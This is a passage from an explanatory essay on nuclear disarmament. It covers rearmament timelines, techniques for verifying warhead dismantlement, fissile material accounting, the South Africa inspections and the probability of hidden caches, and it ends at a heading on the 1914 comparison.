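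MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves gave three reasons not to overstate the claim. Later builders would know that a bomb can be built, which the pioneers did not. They could draw on related skills from the nuclear power industry and from work with conventional explosives. And they might avoid the elaborate route of past programs, most of which treated the first bomb as a step toward a larger and more advanced arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

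Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about the inside of a nuclear weapon and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper. The experiment suggests that new physicists could work out how to design a bomb after the original designers had gone. But the three never had to cast or machine plutonium, which Los Alamos had difficulty doing forty years later.

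The argument still supports a useful but more modest claim than "uninvention", which is that the need for tacit knowledge would slow rearmament without preventing it. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared this need to friction. They expected that after a long enough break, even a state with detailed records would need considerable effort to recreate an arsenal, and that outsiders might notice in time, especially if the state also had to make new fissile material. Some advocates of disarmament now want to encourage this loss of knowledge. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things needed to "unmake" a weapons complex.

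The drawback of forgetting is that states would forget at different rates. Ford suggests that a dictatorship could order its experts to stay, and that a country with simpler designs would have less to remember. Suppose two rivals both expect to need 90 days, but one finds that it has forgotten how to make a key material, as the United States did with Fogbank, and needs 540. Even if both start on the same day, its rival would have a monopoly for 450 days that neither may have foreseen.

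### Schelling's estimate and the range of rebuilding times

Schelling's guess that India might need "a few weeks, or less" is reasonable for the kind of state he had in mind, one that had recently built weapons and kept its people and supplies ready. The American experience does not contradict it, because the United States was trying to recover complicated skills it had let lapse. But his guess does not apply to a state that has disposed of its material, closed its plants and let its experts retire. The few programs that are at all comparable suggest that such a state would need years. His first premise is therefore true however far disarmament has gone, but it supports a race measured in weeks only where disarmament has not gone far.

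Rebuilding an arsenal would also take much longer than building a first bomb. Two RAND analysts quoted by Ford proposed in 1993 that the major powers plan to be able to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months. The United States plans to produce 80 new pits a year at its two sites combined, and at that rate 500 warheads would take more than six years. The proposal could work only if the pits already existed or the factories were far larger.

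The times marked with an asterisk in the table are rough illustrations inferred from the cases above. They assume that the state works without interruption and that nobody attacks its plants. The unmarked time, which Ford quotes from Mazarr, is for partly dismantled weapons, so a state that had taken the warheads themselves apart might need longer.

| What the state has kept | Slowest remaining work | First simple weapon | A few dozen modern warheads |
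|---|---|---|---|
| Components, including pits | Assembly and fitting to missiles or aircraft | Days to weeks* | A few days or weeks |
| Fissile material under guard, but no pits | Making pits and other parts | Weeks to months* | One to ten years, depending on the state of the pit plant* |
| No material, and its plants closed | Producing fissile material | Three to ten years* | Five to fifteen years or more* |

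## Proving that warheads have been dismantled

How quickly a disarmed state could rebuild depends on what it has kept, so its rivals would want to check what it has dismantled. No state has yet tried to prove to an arms control partner that it has dismantled its nuclear weapons, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026). Under their treaties, Washington and Moscow verified the destruction of missiles and bombers, and counted warheads by the vehicles that carried them.

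Inspectors have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. The details that would prove it is real, such as the shape of the plutonium pit and the mix of isotopes in it, are military secrets. A rival that learned them could model the weapon, and a country without nuclear weapons could use them to build its own. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) adds that many people read the NPT as forbidding such disclosure. But if inspectors took the owner's word, the owner could hand over a dummy and keep the weapon.

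### From declaration to disposition

The process starts with a state declaring its warheads and their locations. The list may be incomplete, or the state may later change it to fit what inspectors have found. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a cryptographic exchange of declarations that nobody could alter afterwards. This would hold a state to its original figures, but it would not show whether those figures were true.

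Inspectors must then authenticate each item, which means confirming that it is a real warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of hoax. In an isotopic hoax, the owner replaces a valuable material with a cheaper one of the same shape, for example weapons-grade plutonium with plutonium from a power reactor. In a geometric hoax, the owner presents the right materials in a useless form, such as rough slabs instead of a precisely made shell.

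After that, inspectors need an unbroken chain of custody, so that the warhead they tested is the one that reaches the dismantlement room. Somebody might swap it on the way, or open its container and reseal it. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes seals that guard against this with physical randomness, such as a scatter of reflective particles that nobody could reproduce after breaking the seal.

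The owner's technicians would take the warhead apart out of the inspectors' sight, because its parts are secret too. Inspectors could search the room beforehand and guard its exits, but a single door or waste container they did not know about might be enough for the owner to smuggle out the pit.

The last step is disposition, or what happens to the parts, including the pits that would let a state rebuild quickly. There is an encouraging precedent for uranium. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) recounts that from 1993 to 2013 Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from its weapons stockpile into fuel for American power reactors, while the United States monitored the dilution. Plutonium was more difficult. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* reports that Russia decided to convert plutonium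 to unclassified forms before putting it in a new store at Mayak. This protected the design of the pits but meant nobody could confirm that the plutonium had come from warheads.

### Attributes and templates

Inspectors could authenticate a warhead by testing for attributes, which are properties that any real warhead should have. In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a Russian-built system that tested three attributes by checking whether an object contained plutonium, whether it contained more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether it had less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239. Russian scientists demonstrated the system to a joint audience in 2009. American experts had shown a Russian delegation a six-attribute system at Los Alamos in 2000, and a Chinese weapons institute completed a similar one in 2011.

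Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this has a drawback. Once the parties have set the thresholds, the owner knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. The United States has said that 4 kilograms of plutonium is, hypothetically, enough for one nuclear device. If each warhead in a stockpile contained that much, the owner could remove almost 2 kilograms from each and still pass all three of the Trilateral Initiative's tests. Doing this to 100 warheads would yield nearly 200 kilograms, enough for almost 50 new bombs.

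The alternative is to compare each item with a template, a measurement of a warhead that inspectors already accept as real. This is harder to fool because it compares the item's whole radiation "fingerprint" instead of checking a few thresholds. In a blind test, an American system told apart 16 types of weapons and components. But inspectors must first get hold of a real warhead to measure, and they need some other way to confirm that it is real.

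The usual proposal is to pick a reference warhead at random from a deployed missile, on the assumption that a state would not arm its missiles with dummies. This works only while some missiles are still armed. States on the way to zero would therefore have to collect their reference warheads before they withdrew their forces from deployment, and then guard them jointly until dismantlement was complete.

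### Equipment that both sides can trust

Both methods collect secret data, so for decades designers have put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier is a combination of equipment and procedures that analyzes the measurement and displays only pass or fail, for example with a green or red light.

The owner, or host, has to be sure that the box leaks no secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the green light means the warhead is real. A hidden function could store secrets for the inspector to retrieve, or help the host cheat by turning on the green light for a dummy. The equipment would probably stay at the host's site between inspections, where the host could tamper with it. Opening it up would not rule out a hidden function, because a modern chip can contain millions of components about 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to check.

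Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007, from standard commercial parts. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in assembly code, to see which was easier to check. In 2012 they tested the barrier at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of some hundreds of grams. It can confirm in a laboratory that plutonium is weapons-grade, but both countries stress that it is a research tool and would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

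Engel and Danagoulian suggest a way to protect the host without inspecting every part. The inspectors bring n identical copies of the equipment, the host takes apart all but two, and the inspection uses those two. If the inspectors have rigged exactly two copies, the chance that both survive is

2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies, this is 1 in 45. The inspectors would still need another way to check that the host had not tampered with the surviving pair.

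### The zero-knowledge method

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tried to avoid the problem by never recording the secret. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. Their 2014 *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, developed the idea with calculations but did not yet test it in an experiment.

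Scientific American's *Put Up Your Nukes* explains the method with marbles. A closed bag of 700 marbles stands for a real warhead, and only the host knows the number. The two sides agree in advance on a total of 1,200. The host privately puts 500 marbles in a bucket, then adds the contents of the bag. The inspector counts 1,200 marbles but cannot tell how many came from the bag. If the host used a fake bag of 800, the total would be 1,300 and the inspector would detect the fake.

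A dishonest host could prepare a special bucket of 400 marbles to go with the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which bucket goes with which bag. If one bag is known to be a real warhead and the other is the fake, a swap produces totals of 1,100 and 1,300. The host has an even chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 1 in 32 chance over five rounds. Glaser (2015) therefore put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 percent.

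The real method uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of fast neutrons passes through the warhead, and detectors behind it count those that get through. These counts would normally form something like an X-ray picture, but the host preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture. If the warhead matches the reference, every detector ends at the same agreed total and the picture is blank. The random variation in the counts is also the same as it would be with nothing in the beam, so it reveals nothing about the warhead either.

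Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version at Princeton. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no detector electronics to rig. An arrangement of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead. With an identical arrangement, all seven detectors showed close to the agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. Three altered arrangements were detected beyond reasonable doubt. A fourth, with aluminum in place of one steel cube, was less clear, since chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time.

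They also calculated the odds that a host who presents one reference warhead and nine fakes would escape detection. If the test misses a mismatched pair 10 percent of the time, the odds are up to 19 percent. Inspectors with enough time could lower this as far as they liked by repeating the test.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the method and had doubts about it. They estimated that each measurement might take from tens of minutes to hours. They also noted that a perfect set of results proves only that the objects are alike, so without a trusted reference warhead at every session, they might all be empty containers. A failed test exposes part of the preloaded negative, and so part of the warhead's design. An honest host could fail just by positioning the warhead slightly wrong, so even hosts with nothing to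 hide would have reason to be nervous about the test.

### Resonance methods from MIT

Fast neutrons also pass through different isotopes in much the same way, so a well-chosen substitute for weapons-grade plutonium might go undetected. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses resonances, the particular energies at which each isotope absorbs radiation strongly.

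In the MIT method, a beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead and then strikes a foil containing some of the same isotopes, in amounts that only the host knows. Detectors record the photons that the foil gives off. This signal depends on both the warhead and the foil, so an inspector who does not know what is in the foil cannot work out what is in the warhead. But if the foil stays the same and the next warhead is identical, the signal should be the same.

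Vavrek and colleagues tested this with plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic, which stood in for explosives. They set the alarm level at a difference of 3 standard deviations from the template. When they replaced all the uranium with lead, the signal differed by between 7.9 and 10.7 standard deviations, and when they replaced half, it differed by 4.6. A second measurement of the genuine object differed by only 1.7. Measuring each object took about an hour. Real warheads are thicker and their key isotopes give weaker signals, so a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million might need from 15 minutes to five hours for each view.

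Engel and Danagoulian switched from photons to slow neutrons and used molybdenum and tungsten in place of two isotopes of plutonium. In measurements of about five minutes each, they rejected objects with the wrong proportions of the metals and accepted identical ones. A square block substituted for a cylinder looked the same head-on, but turning it 45 degrees revealed the difference. A layer of explosives 6.5 centimeters thick would weaken the beam about a thousandfold, so the method is best suited to a pit that technicians have already removed from the warhead. Inspectors would have to rely on the chain of custody up to that point.

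The newest version, from Kowitt and colleagues, also eliminates digital electronics. Their information barrier has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. Secret data pass through only 15 of them. The device counts neutrons in two agreed time windows, one of which corresponds to an energy at which uranium-235 absorbs neutrons, and the inspector sees only the counts. It separated highly enriched from depleted uranium by six standard deviations. The highly enriched uranium was weapons-usable, unlike the material in the earlier experiments, but it was a thin foil and not a warhead part. The team has not yet tested plutonium or a geometric hoax, and it leaves open how the two sides would certify the detector, the cables and the neutron source.

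None of the MIT methods is strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector keeps a scrambled measurement and not just a verdict. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms* examines mathematically what someone could reconstruct from such measurements. Researchers outside the West are also interested in this kind of verification, and Kowitt and colleagues cite recent work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy on a related protocol that uses deep learning.

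### What happened when people rehearsed inspections

Governments have also rehearsed inspections, and the difficulties were mostly human. The British Pugwash Group (2012) traces the early work to an American trial in 1967, Field Test 34. The British-Norwegian project was the first in which a nuclear-armed state worked on verifying dismantlement with a state that had no nuclear weapons. After two exercises in Norway, the partners held one in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where Norwegians played inspectors from the fictional state of Luvania.

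The inspectors' hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The inspectors received no building plans and could not move around freely, so they could not identify routes someone might use to remove material. The hosts also would not discuss how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal would hold or whether someone could fool a radiation detector. Safety rules also reduced their time. The inspectors left unsure how the facility fitted into the dismantlement process and without a suitable plan for inspecting it.

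Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should agree on detailed procedures well before any visit, and that inspectors would probably need several visits to prepare. They also warned against confusing trust, a belief in the other side's good intentions, with confidence, which rests on evidence. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts may mistake trust for confidence.

In an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the two sides disagreed over who should check the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the monitoring team did not expect to have to justify its tests, while the hosts wanted an equal say, partly because a mishandled test could make an honest state appear to be cheating. The monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive, and the hosts took the rebuffs to mean that the monitors were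 not sincere about cooperating. Rivals would presumably find such an exercise harder than these close allies did.

The largest continuing effort is the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which by 2024 had 30 member countries plus the European Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024). Its members have divided dismantlement into 14 steps. They have visited the British air base that hosted LETTERPRESS, a four-nation exercise in 2017, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that "tough challenges remain" but that technologies and procedures already identified should make multinational monitoring possible. The partnership held a hands-on exercise called NuDiVe in 2019 and again in 2022, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement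 Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*.

IPNDV's optimism seems reasonable for cooperative governments, but it is less certain that rivals would allow the necessary access. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a report from a Vienna research center, emphasizes that law and domestic politics shape verification along with technology. The hosts in 2010 severely restricted their visitors even though nothing was at stake.

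### Warheads missing from the list

All of these methods start with the owner's own list of its warheads. Suppose a state has 1,020 warheads, declares 1,000 and hides the rest. Inspectors with perfect equipment could confirm that all 1,000 are real, follow each one to the dismantlement room and watch its plutonium go into permanent disposal, and the state would still have 20 warheads.

Authentication would catch a state that declared all 1,020 of its warheads and handed over 20 dummies. But a state that can leave real warheads off the list has no need to make fakes. It needs them only if inspectors have a good independent estimate of how many warheads there should be, because its declaration then has to match that estimate. The estimate must come from outside the dismantlement process, chiefly from evidence of how much fissile material the state has produced.

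## Accounting for fissile material and the problem of hidden stocks

Schelling's second premise is that inspectors cannot rule out hidden fissile material, so responsible governments will assume that others have kept some. Carlson (2018), in *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons and Providing Assurance against Breakout*, says inspectors must check that a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the declared items are what the state says they are, and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. Authenticating warheads helps show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. Inspectors cannot directly observe that there is no hidden stock, so they have to work out what traces one would leave and look for them.

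One such trace is a gap in the accounts, since a state can hide only material that it has made or acquired.

### Material balances

A material balance works much like a bank statement. Accountants add up all the material a state has acquired, subtract everything it has used, discarded or given away, and compare the result with what they can measure in its stores:

inventory difference = acquired − removed − measured stock

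The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance* (2012) reports that the government acquired 111.7 metric tons of plutonium between 1944 and 2009, nearly all of it from its own reactors. It removed 14.0 tons, including 7.8 tons discarded as waste and 3.4 tons used in the war and in tests. After a correction of 0.1 tons for classified transactions and rounding, 97.8 tons should have remained. The measured stock was 95.4 tons, which is 2.4 tons less, or 300 significant quantities.

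American accountants used to call this figure "material unaccounted for". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals* lists causes other than theft, such as residues inside plant equipment, poor measurements of waste and recording errors. About two-thirds of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when measurements were less accurate. Later findings support this explanation. The difference was 2.8 tons in 1994 and later shrank because workers recovered 0.4 tons while clearing out Rocky Flats and Hanford. By 2009 the department also estimated that its waste contained 9.7 tons of plutonium, 1.9 tons more than its records showed as discarded, which could explain most of the remaining difference.

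The waste figures are uncertain. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* estimated that about 12.7 tons had been discarded by 2009. This is 4.9 tons more than US records show, a gap about twice the inventory difference. If the estimate is right, the United States probably made more plutonium than it recorded.

The United States drew up this account voluntarily from its own records. A foreign inspector given the same figures could not tell from them alone whether the 2.4 tons was in old waste drums or in a vault.

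### The size of the stocks

At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 tons of separated plutonium, according to the latest estimate from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Together these come to well over 100,000 significant quantities. About 1,100 tons of the uranium and 140 tons of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. Russia had about 88 tons of that plutonium and the United States had 38.4 tons. No other state had more than about 6 tons.

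Less than 8 tons of the uranium, under 1 percent, is under international safeguards. The figure for plutonium is 165 tons, most of which is civilian material in France or belongs to states without nuclear weapons. It also includes 15 tons in Russia that the United States has a right to monitor but probably no longer inspects.

In stocks this large, a small percentage error amounts to enough material for many bombs. One percent of 100 tons of plutonium is 1 ton, or 125 significant quantities. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, part of a 2005 study by the U.S. National Academies, concluded that even the most thorough inspections were unlikely to reduce the uncertainty below about 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium.

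However, a state could not safely hide an amount equal to that whole margin. The Academies give the example of a state with 100 tons of material, which inspectors can estimate to within 2 tons with 95 percent confidence. The inspectors raise the alarm if the state declares less than the bottom of their range. A state that hides 0.4 tons, or 50 significant quantities, has a 94 percent chance of passing. On the same assumptions, the chance is 50 percent if it hides 2 tons and 2.5 percent if it hides 4. But an honest state would pass only 97.5 percent of the time, so the test can barely distinguish it from one that has hidden 0.4 tons.

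Fetter and Oelrich (2010), who are optimistic about verification in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, also assume that a state could be confident of hiding an amount of material equal to about a fifth of the uncertainty in its total production, provided that it kept the secret and its records did not reveal the stock. They put that uncertainty at 5 percent, so the state could hide 1 percent of everything it had produced. The table gives both sets of estimates in significant quantities.

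| State | Uncertainty in the accounts (National Academies) | Possible hidden stock (Fetter and Oelrich) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,000 | 600 |
| United States | 1,400 | 400 |
| France | 60 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 10 |
| China | 40 | 10 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1 |
| Israel | 1 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| North Korea | Less than 1 | 0 |

These figures are old, and India and Pakistan have kept producing fissile material for weapons. The stocks would also be enough for about twice as many weapons if each needed only 4 kilograms of plutonium or 12 of uranium-235, as the American physicist Steve Fetter assumed in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (1996). The two columns are not fully independent, because Fetter also co-wrote a summary of the Academies' study with Rusek, *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. But the differences between countries are so large that better data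 would probably not change the main finding, that Russia and the United States are by far the hardest cases.

Secrecy about warheads makes the accounts harder to check while some weapons remain. Suppose a state declares 500 kilograms of plutonium, all of it in 100 weapons. Even if inspectors are sure of the total, they cannot be sure that each weapon contains 5 kilograms. If each contains only 4, the other 100 kilograms is enough for another 25 weapons. The Academies therefore wanted states to declare how much material each type of weapon contains, which states currently treat as highly secret.

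### Nuclear archaeology

Production records can be wrong or forged, and some no longer exist. *Nuclear archaeology* (Fetter 1993) describes how inspectors could check surviving records against physical evidence left in old reactors and enrichment plants.

The best-developed method works on graphite reactors, which several states used to make plutonium for weapons. Graphite contains traces of other elements, such as titanium. While the reactor runs, titanium atoms absorb neutrons and turn into heavier isotopes, so the ratio between isotopes shifts. A laboratory can measure this ratio in a sample and calculate how many neutrons reached that part of the reactor, without knowing how much titanium was there originally. A model of the reactor then converts that figure into an estimate of all the plutonium the reactor ever made.

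The Academies reported that the error could be as low as 2 percent, though in 1996 Fetter had expected about 10 percent. Hanford's nine reactors made 67.4 tons of plutonium, according to World Nuclear News' *US details plutonium stocks*, so even a 2 percent error would be about 1.35 tons, or nearly 170 significant quantities.

The method also needs a reactor that inspectors can still sample. Russia planned to seal its 13 old graphite reactors behind radiation barriers, which would make sampling much harder. As of 2005 nobody had developed a comparable technique for the reactors at Savannah River, which used heavy water instead of graphite and made another 36.1 tons of plutonium. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) proposes studying the waste from plants that extracted the plutonium, which might help where the reactor no longer exists.

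Enriched uranium is harder to account for. In an example from the Academies, an enrichment plant turns 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium into 4 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium, which still contains 0.35 percent uranium-235. Inspectors could measure the depleted uranium to infer how much uranium-235 the plant had removed. But if it actually contained 0.34 percent, the plant would have made almost 3 percent more weapons-grade uranium. The United States has about 500,000 tons of depleted uranium, stored in some 60,000 cylinders, from decades of producing both weapons material and reactor fuel. The Academies thought that measuring a random sample could help confirm the plants' records, but that a full inventory would be very costly and still not accurate enough to be useful.

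*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) tests another way to estimate how much enriched uranium a plant has produced. Uranium gives off alpha particles, which damage PTFE, a plastic found in enrichment equipment. In experiments, the researchers could reliably detect the amount of damage they would expect from making the uranium for one weapon, so inspectors might eventually be able to use the method. For now, the paper puts the uncertainty in past production of enriched uranium at 120 tons either way, enough for about 5,000 weapons.

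### How inspectors checked South Africa

South Africa is the only country known to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six simple uranium bombs in the 1980s. It secretly began dismantling them in July 1990 and finished within a year, by which time it had also destroyed documents and recast the uranium into standard shapes for storage. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and accepted IAEA safeguards that September. The IAEA's member states then asked the agency to verify that the country's declared inventory was complete, which led to the *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* (1992).

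Three of the IAEA's inspectors described the inspections in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). The inspections began in November 1991, so the team had been checking the uranium for 16 months when President F. W. de Klerk announced, in March 1993, that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. The IAEA then added weapons experts to the team (von Baeckmann et al., 1995). The government gave the inspectors a history of the program and a list of the people who had worked on it, and let them visit any relevant site and interview former staff.

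The inspectors easily confirmed that the declared uranium was in storage. To find out whether any was missing, they had to establish how much the enrichment plant at Valindaba had made. South Africa said the plant had produced far less than its design allowed, partly because of accidents and partly because it had also made reactor fuel. At first, much more uranium-235 seemed to have gone into the plant than had come out.

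The explanation was that the operators had kept poor records of how much uranium-235 remained in the plant's depleted uranium, about 370 tons held in some 600 cylinders. Measuring every cylinder would have been expensive, so the inspectors measured samples, which confirmed that the depleted uranium contained substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts showed. They also used the plant's original handwritten operating records, which they judged authentic, to recalculate its output day by day.

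According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying Dismantlement South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA had concluded by September 1993 that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with South Africa's declaration, but it was still checking the low-enriched uranium. The remaining uncertainty was less than 25 kilograms, about 5 percent of the declared stock and less than one significant quantity.

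South Africa's case is good evidence that inspectors can reach a convincing answer even if a state has dismantled its weapons before they arrive. South Africa had destroyed documents from its weapons program, but the enrichment plant's records, which the inspectors needed most, survived. The government also cooperated fully and had little reason to cheat, since it faced no nuclear-armed enemy and worried more about who would control the bombs during the transition to majority rule.

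The small size of South Africa's program was an even bigger advantage, since the same 5 percent uncertainty in Russia's 88 tons of weapons plutonium would be 4.4 tons, or 550 significant quantities. Even in South Africa's case, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, spoke in 1992 of the "inherent difficulty in verifying the completeness of an original inventory" after a long nuclear program.

### Searching for the stock itself

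Where the accounts leave a gap, inspectors have to look for the material. Satellites are good at finding the plants that make it. The Academies calculated that a reactor capable of producing ten significant quantities of plutonium a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. An existing stock needs no reactor and few staff, so intelligence agencies would have much less evidence to find. Herzog (2025) describes an intensifying race between technologies that help states acquire nuclear weapons and those that help others detect them.

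Inspectors could also have the right to visit a suspected site at short notice. Fetter modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The challenged state must let the inspectors in, though it can cover equipment and remove papers to protect unrelated secrets. Procedures for nuclear sites are still at an early stage. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a March 2023 trial of ways to confirm that a storage site contains no nuclear weapons.

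Inspectors need to know where to go. If they search the wrong place, a cheating state can present the result as proof of its innocence. Fetter recommended frequent inspections, even in countries that nobody suspected, so that requesting one would not amount to an accusation.

Inspectors are most likely to learn where a hidden stock is from someone who knows the secret. In the 1980s the technician Mordechai Vanunu publicly described Israel's undeclared nuclear work, and the far more repressive governments of Iraq and North Korea have also had high-level defections. Some advocates of disarmament want to encourage such disclosures through "societal verification", in which states would pass laws that require citizens to report violations to an international body and protect those who do. Fetter and Oelrich also suggest offering a large cash reward and giving inspectors the right to interview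 workers privately and escort informants out of the country.

How well whistle-blowing works depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it each year. If 20 people know, the chance that the secret survives for 20 years is 0.999 to the power of 400, or 67 percent. If 300 people know, which is the most that South Africa's weapons program reportedly employed at any one time, the chance is about 1 in 400. Whistle-blowers are therefore a much better safeguard against a new weapons program than against an old cache. Fetter also warned against relying on them in countries with secretive governments, and noted that even the United States had kept some secrets for a remarkably long time.

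### What a clean search would prove

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a disarmed rival has kept a secret cache, and that inspectors would find such a cache 70 percent of the time. They search and find nothing. Among 1,000 rivals like this one, 100 would have caches, and the inspectors would miss 30 of them. They would also find nothing in the 900 honest states. So 30 of the 930 clean searches, or about 3 percent, would be wrong. More generally, if p is the chance of a cache before the search and d is the chance of finding one that exists, the chance that remains after a clean search is

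p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

After disarmament, each of the nine former nuclear powers would have eight others to worry about. If the remaining risk of a hidden cache were 3.2 percent for each country, the chance that at least one of the eight still had one would be 1 − (1 − 0.032)^8, or about 23 percent. To reduce this below 5 percent, inspectors would need to find about 94 percent of all caches.

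The calculation assumes that each state decides independently whether to cheat, and that the inspectors' success in one country is unrelated to their success in another. Neither assumption is very realistic. Schelling expected governments to hide material because they thought others would. At the opposite extreme, if all eight states cheat or none does, and the inspectors find every cache or miss every one, the chance that any cache remains is only 3 percent, but if one remains, all eight do.

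The 70 percent figure is also invented, and it would be hard to replace with a real one. Listner, Canty and colleagues contrast the search for undeclared activities with inspections at declared sites, where analysts have quantified the chances of detection. In *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence*, Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues (2024) developed a Bayesian model of how much confidence inspectors can have in their counts, but those are counts of items that a treaty already covers.

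More searching helps only if it can find what earlier searches missed. A second, independent search that found nothing would reduce the 23 percent to about 8 percent. Fetter and Oelrich expected confidence to grow over 10 to 20 years, as old warheads came due for maintenance, and to become high only after several decades. But Fetter had cautioned in 1996 that confidence might grow without good reason, because the chance of finding a well-hidden cache may not increase much with time. He also thought doubts could return if relations between states worsened.

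### Schelling's refrigerator and the optimists

Schelling remarked that he could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in his refrigerator. Bollfrass (2009) replied in *Freezer Burn, Part I* that this might be true but has little bearing on whether disarmament is feasible. Only the nine states that already have unsafeguarded material could hide any at the outset, Bollfrass argued, and inspectors would almost certainly catch most of them. But Russia and the United States could presumably each hide at least several dozen bombs, or the material for them.

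Even Fetter, one of the optimists, wrote in 1996 that "one could never be certain" that a country with a substantial arsenal had disarmed completely. He and Oelrich argue for a less demanding standard, under which inspectors need only detect a militarily significant violation in time for other states to respond. They put the threshold for such a violation at between several dozen and 100 deliverable weapons. They estimate that verification would meet this standard in the smaller nuclear powers but not in Russia and the United States, where possible hidden stocks amount to 600 and 400 significant quantities of fissile material, respectively. They accept that these two countries would need to be exceptionally open.

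The first half of Schelling's premise is therefore right for the two largest nuclear powers but much weaker for the rest. The second half, that responsible governments would assume the worst, is a claim about p. If p is 50 percent instead of 10, the same clean search leaves a 23 percent chance that any given state has a cache and an 88 percent chance that at least one of the eight does. That difference in p matters more than any plausible improvement in detectors would. South Africa persuaded the world that it had disarmed partly because nobody could see a reason for it to cheat.

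Fetter proposed starting early, while states still have thousands of warheads and no immediate plan to disarm. Such states have little reason to lie about how many warheads they have, and inspectors could spend years checking their figures before small errors became important. Governments are now moving in the opposite direction. In May 2025 the United States ended its program to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium, and that October Russia formally left an agreement under which it had promised to keep 25 tons of weapons plutonium out of military use. SIPRI finds that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals. The people who ran the early plants are also dying, so some of the evidence inspectors would need is being lost.

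## The rearmament race and the incentive to strike first

Even if inspectors could account for all fissile material, two disarmed states could still race to rebuild their arsenals. Schelling expected that a major war, or the approach of one, would make them want to rearm, and that each would prepare in advance to race and to strike first. Waltz also predicted, in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, that a state afraid for its existence would set off a "mad scramble to rearm". No disarmed nuclear powers have run such a race, so the argument depends on theory and on comparisons with other crises.

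### The comparison with 1914

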